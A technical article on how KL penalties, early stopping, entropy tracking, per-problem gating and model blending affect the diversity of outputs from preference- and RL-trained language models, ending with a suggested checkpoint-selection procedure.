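| HumanEval, programming | Under 10% | – | 10% |

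Narrowing is greatest for instruction following and least for HumanEval under either calculation. The MBPP figure is uncertain because the share calculated from the paper's scores is much larger than the 38% given in its text.

HumanEval may also understate the narrowing. The correct-only score includes a problem only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model succeeded in just 1.6% of attempts. Its score is therefore based on a few problems, probably easy ones that allow less variety, while the trained models' scores cover most of the test.

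This split affects what a stronger KL penalty can achieve. As in the earlier four-answer example, wrong answers usually disappear even at a fairly high β, and a β high enough to keep them would also lower accuracy. A moderate increase in β is more likely to preserve variety among correct answers. A stronger penalty could therefore be worth using on IFEval but not on HumanEval, even if total diversity fell by the same amount on both.

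Diversity among correct answers is useful when a system samples several answers and chooses the most frequent one. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero mathematics model and a Think model with its reasoning suppressed were each right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse, and choosing the most frequent answer raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

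### Counting only good outputs

If a model rarely produces usable answers, preference training can increase the number of different good ones even as it makes the typical answers more alike. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested this by giving Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but not what the program should do. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

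By this standard, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base or SFT models, although ordinary measures often showed less diversity. Their valid programs were less varied, but they produced enough more of them to outweigh this. Suppose two models each write 100 programs. The first writes 20 that work, with 18 different behaviours, and the second writes 80 that work, with 40 different behaviours. The second has more than twice as many distinct working programs, even though only 50% of its working programs are distinct, compared with 90% for the first.

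Shypula and colleagues found a similar advantage in creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity. The models they compared are now old, and some of the comparisons are between models from different developers, so the training data may explain part of the result. One of the two programming scores also counts a valid program and a failed one as different, so it does not measure only the variety among valid ones.

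The result from Shypula and colleagues suggests that training could first increase useful variety and then reduce it. While many outputs are still poor, a smaller β or a longer run can add good ones. Once nearly all outputs are acceptable, further training can add few new ones and may only make the outputs more alike. A more capable starting model would reach this point sooner. Shypula and colleagues compared finished models, so they did not test this prediction. In the SuperHF experiments, a wider range of β values worked when training started from an instruction-tuned model rather than plain LLaMA, which also suggests that the best setting depends on the starting model.

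### More varied words, less varied content

Olmo 3's stories became more varied in wording but less varied in content. One possible reason is that the model repeated the same plot in different words. For example, sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle can share almost no phrases. EAD would be high, but embedding distance would be low because the plot is the same.

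Repetition within an output can also produce this pattern. EAD pools the text of all 16 outputs, so a single story that repeats a sentence lowers the score just as copying between stories does. Base models are prone to such loops at low temperatures. If post-training removes the loops, EAD can rise even if the stories contain fewer distinct ideas. The base model's scores on story prompts are consistent with this explanation, since raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased EAD by about 50% but embedding distance by only 9%.

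On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the two measures moved in opposite directions at every stage of the Think line.

| | EAD | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.37 | 0.279 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.083 |
| After DPO | 0.62 | 0.059 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.091 |

A researcher who used only EAD would conclude that DPO made these summaries more diverse and that reinforcement learning made them less diverse. The direction of the change also depends on the task. Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning was associated with less varied wording in programs but more varied wording in stories, so two sweeps of β that both use EAD could disagree if one tests code and the other fiction.

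## Can early stopping preserve diversity?

Early stopping can preserve some diversity, but much of the loss can occur while quality is still improving. Choosing when to stop is also hard, because reward, KL distance and token entropy can all look normal while the answers become more alike. In one set of RLVR experiments, skipping problems that the model already solved preserved more diversity than stopping the whole run early.

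### Can an earlier stop replace the penalty?

The case for early stopping starts from Gao and colleagues' finding that PPO runs with different KL coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance. A penalty made gold reward level off sooner, at a point the run without a penalty also passed through. A developer who cared only about gold reward could therefore drop the penalty and stop training at the chosen KL distance. Gao and colleagues tested this with one policy size and mostly default PPO settings, and warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

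However, at a given KL distance, the penalized runs scored higher on the proxy reward model but had the same gold scores, so the two approaches did not produce the same policies. Their proxy scores may be higher because a penalized run takes more steps to reach a given distance, which gives it longer to exploit the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not compare diversity, so their result doesn't show that stopping early protects it as well as a penalty does.

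In an idealized model of training, the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose each answer's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's average reward. After time t, the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( t × r(y) ),

which is the optimal policy at β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 10 therefore gives the same policy as training to convergence at β = 0.1.

Real training can depart from this path, especially when several answers are equally good. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified problem that GRPO without a KL penalty eventually settles on a single good option, as Lochab and colleagues saw in simulation. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, does the same without the penalty, but with the penalty it keeps the good options in their original proportions. Early stopping gives the policy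 less time to drift from those proportions but, unlike the penalty, doesn't pull it back towards them.

### Stopping when quality levels off

Developers usually decide when to stop training early by measuring performance on held-out data. In supervised learning, they typically keep the checkpoint with the best validation loss or accuracy. In preference training, they can use a win rate or the score from a separate reward model, either of which can detect overoptimization.

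A win rate is a poor measure of diversity because each answer is judged separately. For the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues found that win rates on two sets of news summaries rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for the final Think and Instruct models, while the summaries became more alike. These figures are from finished models, not checkpoints within a run, but they show that a large gain in quality can accompany a large loss of diversity.

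A plateau in quality is more useful, because further training would then add little quality to offset the lost diversity. But in Chen and colleagues' standard RLVR run, stopping at the plateau, around epoch 5, would have avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256. Developers also need several more checkpoints to confirm a plateau, so it makes sense to save earlier ones and go back to one of them.

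### Limiting the KL distance

A developer can instead stop once the policy reaches a set KL distance, or adjust the penalty to hold it there. Ziegler and colleagues took the second approach in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, gives the rule for their adaptive controller:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

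new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured distance is 9. The error is 3/6 = 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2. β is then multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, for example rising from 0.100 to 0.102. If the distance stayed that high, β would take 35 updates to double. These small changes prevent one noisy estimate from disrupting training. If the distance falls below the target, β shrinks, which constrains the policy less.

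The controller makes runs easier to compare, because different seeds end at about the same distance. But it doesn't guarantee much diversity, because policies at equal distances can have very different entropies. As in the earlier river example, a distance of 6 nats is enough for a policy to settle on any type of answer that makes up at least 0.25% of the reference's answers.

A KL limit can also fail as a stopping rule because the KL distance does not always keep rising during training. It rose throughout Gao and colleagues' RL runs, but Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, without a KL penalty, in which the distance rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing. A limit set above that range would never have stopped the run.

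### What entropy can and cannot show

Entropy is easy to record, and a change in its direction can be an early sign that quality is about to fall. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tracked entropy while training Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on preference pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. At intervals during training, they measured the entropy and total probability of the ten most likely next tokens. They also measured EAD across prompts and used a reward model to estimate the chance that the trained model's answer would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

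With DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in the estimated chance of winning. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. This made the outputs more random, which can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend watching both entropy and the total probability of the ten most likely tokens.

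These are mainly warnings about quality, not lost variety. In the DPO and IPO runs, EAD across prompts kept rising after entropy began to fall. Shi and colleagues attribute the extra variety partly to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, so a developer who tracked only EAD might have thought the model was improving.

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but a fixed threshold may trigger too late. For example, if entropy rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and then falls, a threshold of 0.9 won't trigger until well after the peak. The start of the decline is a better signal, although a developer has to smooth the curve to distinguish it from noise.

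More recently, *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* found that image generators lost diversity while their policy entropy stayed constant. The noise schedule fixes that entropy, so measuring it could not reveal the loss.

The researchers trained one of these generators, FLUX.dev, with a version of GRPO, using PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, as the reward. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The table gives the Vendi score, here based on features from DINO, an image-recognition network.

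| FLUX.dev | PickScore | ImageReward, a second quality score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 |
| GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 |
| GRPO with a bonus for visual variety | 0.240 | 1.446 | 4.10 |

The KL penalty recovered about a third of the lost diversity, but more than half of the gain in PickScore was lost. The bonus preserved more diversity with a smaller loss of reward. Because it rewards a spread of images in PickScore's features, the improvement in DINO's features is fairly independent evidence of greater diversity.

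An entropy threshold would not have stopped any of these runs. It might not fail as completely in a language model, but entropy can still stay high if the wording varies while every answer contains the same idea.

Developers can also log the spread of rewards with no extra work. In the image experiments, it fell along with diversity. However, it also falls when training removes bad outputs, which is usually desirable. In RLVR, it is zero whenever all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, however different they are.

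### Measuring the answers themselves

The most direct way to check per-input diversity is to sample several answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint and compare their meanings. With 200 prompts and 16 answers each, this takes 3,200 answers per checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on all of them, so a modest set of prompts may be enough for an early warning, but not for estimating the diversity loss on every task, because the same training stage can affect tasks differently.

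A diversity score also has to be combined with a quality measure. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) illustrates the problem in a simulation with several clusters of possible outputs, one of which is the target. Some policies trained at a large β covered more of the original distribution but rarely produced outputs in the target cluster. Choosing the checkpoint with the widest coverage would have meant choosing a policy that had not learned the task.

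For tasks with checkable answers, developers can also track pass@k at large k. This takes a lot of computation, since 256 attempts at each of 500 problems make 128,000 answers per checkpoint. Small test sets also give noisy results. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues list the full run of one method, W-RF, in two sets of results, and its pass@256 on OlympiadBench is 74.6% in one and 73.7% in the other. A one-point difference between checkpoints is therefore a weak reason to choose one over another.

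Pass@k can also miss a loss of diversity on problems that the model never solves, because the score is already zero. The number of different final answers can still show the loss. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced this number below the base model's even on unsolved training questions, and concludes that the loss of diversity spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Fewer different wrong answers could therefore be an early sign, before pass@k changes, that the model is exploring less.

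### What developers do

Most published recipes control training length or update size, but diversity is rarely the stated reason. One pass through the data is common for preference pairs, as in Shi and colleagues' work and the DPO stage of Olmo 3. RLVR runs vary more. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, following an earlier recipe.

Adaptive control of KL distance has become less common. Lambert reports that the widely used training library TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and that another library, Open Instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Developers still watch the KL curve, mainly because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

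Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In the TMax project, which trains agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. The main concern in such projects is unstable training over long sequences of actions.

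These recipes instead limit the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly older version that generated the samples. This can prevent a destructive update, but it does not limit the total change over a long run, so a model could still lose most of its output diversity through thousands of small updates.

Research on choosing checkpoints also tends to focus on accuracy. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses unstable performance during training, especially in very small models. It uses the training logs to rank checkpoints by how well they do on difficult samples, which it identifies from the model's uncertainty. The top-ranked checkpoint may be more capable, but the method does not check whether its answers are varied.

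*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* trained small SmolLM2 models with PPO and DPO and chose checkpoints that balanced reward against diversity, because the checkpoint with the highest reward may produce only a few high-scoring texts. But it used this rule to compare two orders of training fairly, so its main results do not show how much diversity early stopping saved.

### Stopping on one problem at a time

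A model may have nothing more to gain from one problem while it is still learning from another, so a single stopping point for the whole run is a compromise. Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, reduces or stops updates for each problem separately, according to how often the model solves it.

The method starts from the rate at which pass@k improves as the chance of success, p, increases:

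k × (1 − p)^(k−1).

Since p is unknown, the algorithm starts with a uniform distribution for p from 0 to 1 and updates it after eight attempts. The problem's weight is the average of the formula over the updated distribution.

Chen and colleagues used k = 16 in training. The formula then gives these weights:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
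| 4 or more | 0 |

With four correct answers, the calculated weight would be 0.05, which is below the cut-off of 0.09, so the algorithm skips the problem. If the model later solves the problem less often, the algorithm resumes training on it.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with early stopping and with a simpler rule that skips problems the model solves in at least six of eight attempts. All the trained models in the table used W-RF, which gives less weight to correct answers than standard RLVR.

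| | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Full run, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping problems solved 6 or more times | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

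Early stopping recovered about three quarters of the pass@256 lost on OlympiadBench and half of that lost on MinervaMath. Bayesian Boundary Gating recovered all of the loss on both benchmarks and had slightly higher pass@1 than the early-stopped model. On AIME 2025, Bayesian Boundary Gating had a pass@256 of 63.3%, three problems more than the 53.3% of both the untrained model and the model stopped after five epochs.

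The differences between the two ways of skipping problems are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Skipping problems has a clearer advantage over the full run, but it lowers pass@1 by 1.4 to 1.8 points on the two tests in the table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may outweigh the advantage when users see only one answer. They also tested only 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. The method saves less computation than one might expect, because the model still has to attempt a problem before the algorithm can skip it.

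The finding that lost diversity spreads between questions is another reason to stop training on solved problems. This would be harder with learned preferences, because a reward model has no criterion for when a prompt is "solved". Developers could skip prompts whose sampled answers all exceed a quality threshold, but errors in the reward model could make them stop too soon or too late.

### Blending a trained model with its reference

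A developer who has trained for too long can recover some diversity by combining the trained model with the reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the blend

π_blend(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) × π_trained(y)^λ.

The blend is the reference policy at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. If the trained policy is optimal for β, the blend is exactly the optimal policy for β/λ. In the earlier four-answer example, blending the β = 0.05 policy equally with the reference gives the policy for β = 0.1, which raises the effective number of answers from 1.47 to 1.99.

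Liu and colleagues cannot apply the formula to whole answers because there are too many possible answers, so they blend the two models' scores for each next token. They report that the result behaves much like a model retrained at the corresponding β. Developers can therefore test many penalty strengths after a single training run and retrain only at the most promising one.

Blending works less well after a severe collapse. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two answers, but the trained policy gives one of them 99.9% of the time. An equal blend still gives that answer 97% of the time. At λ = 0.1 its share falls to 67%, but the blend has also lost most of what the model learned in training. This loss can be dangerous. In an example from Liu and colleagues, given a request for help making a fake credit card, the trained model, Zephyr-7B, produced a warning against it, the blend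 at λ = 1/6 produced a general overview, and the reference model produced instructions.

Running two models also roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate an answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the blend. Averaging the two models' weights is simpler, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse than blending their token scores.

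Weight averaging can work better than early stopping. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on worked mathematics solutions for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k peaked much earlier, so no single checkpoint maximized both. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint gave a higher pass@1 than the late one and a higher pass@k than the early one. The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO than an early-stopped checkpoint. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, so averaging may be less effective after preference training.

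Related methods for image models show a similar trade-off. *RefMix* (2026) can use the reference model for the first generation steps, which determine the rough layout, and the trained model for the rest. Using the reference model for more of the steps generally produces more varied images with lower rewards. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) instead mixes in the reference model during training. Giving it a 15% share of the mixture raised the average visual difference between images for the same prompt from 0.414 to 0.580, compared with 0.652 for the base model.

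### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

The following procedure is an inference from this evidence, not a tested recipe.

1. Before training, choose a few hundred prompts that resemble real use. Sample 16 answers to each from the starting model, then repeat the sampling to see how much the diversity score varies by chance.
2. Decide how much quality is worth giving up for diversity. The answer will differ between a chatbot that shows one reply and a system that chooses the best of many.
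3. Save checkpoints throughout the run, with more of them near the start, where diversity often falls fastest.
4. Log the reward, entropy, answer length and KL distance from the original model. If one of them changes direction or jumps, evaluate the nearby checkpoints instead of stopping automatically.
5. At each saved checkpoint, measure quality with a judge that played no part in training. Measure diversity only among answers that meet a minimum standard, and add pass@k if a program can check the answers.
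6. Blend the final model with the reference at a few values of λ, such as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and include the blends in the comparison.
7. Discard any candidate that falls below the chosen quality level, and pick the most diverse of the rest.
8. Test that candidate on new prompts, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If it has still lost too much diversity, change the rewards, the training pairs or β and train again.
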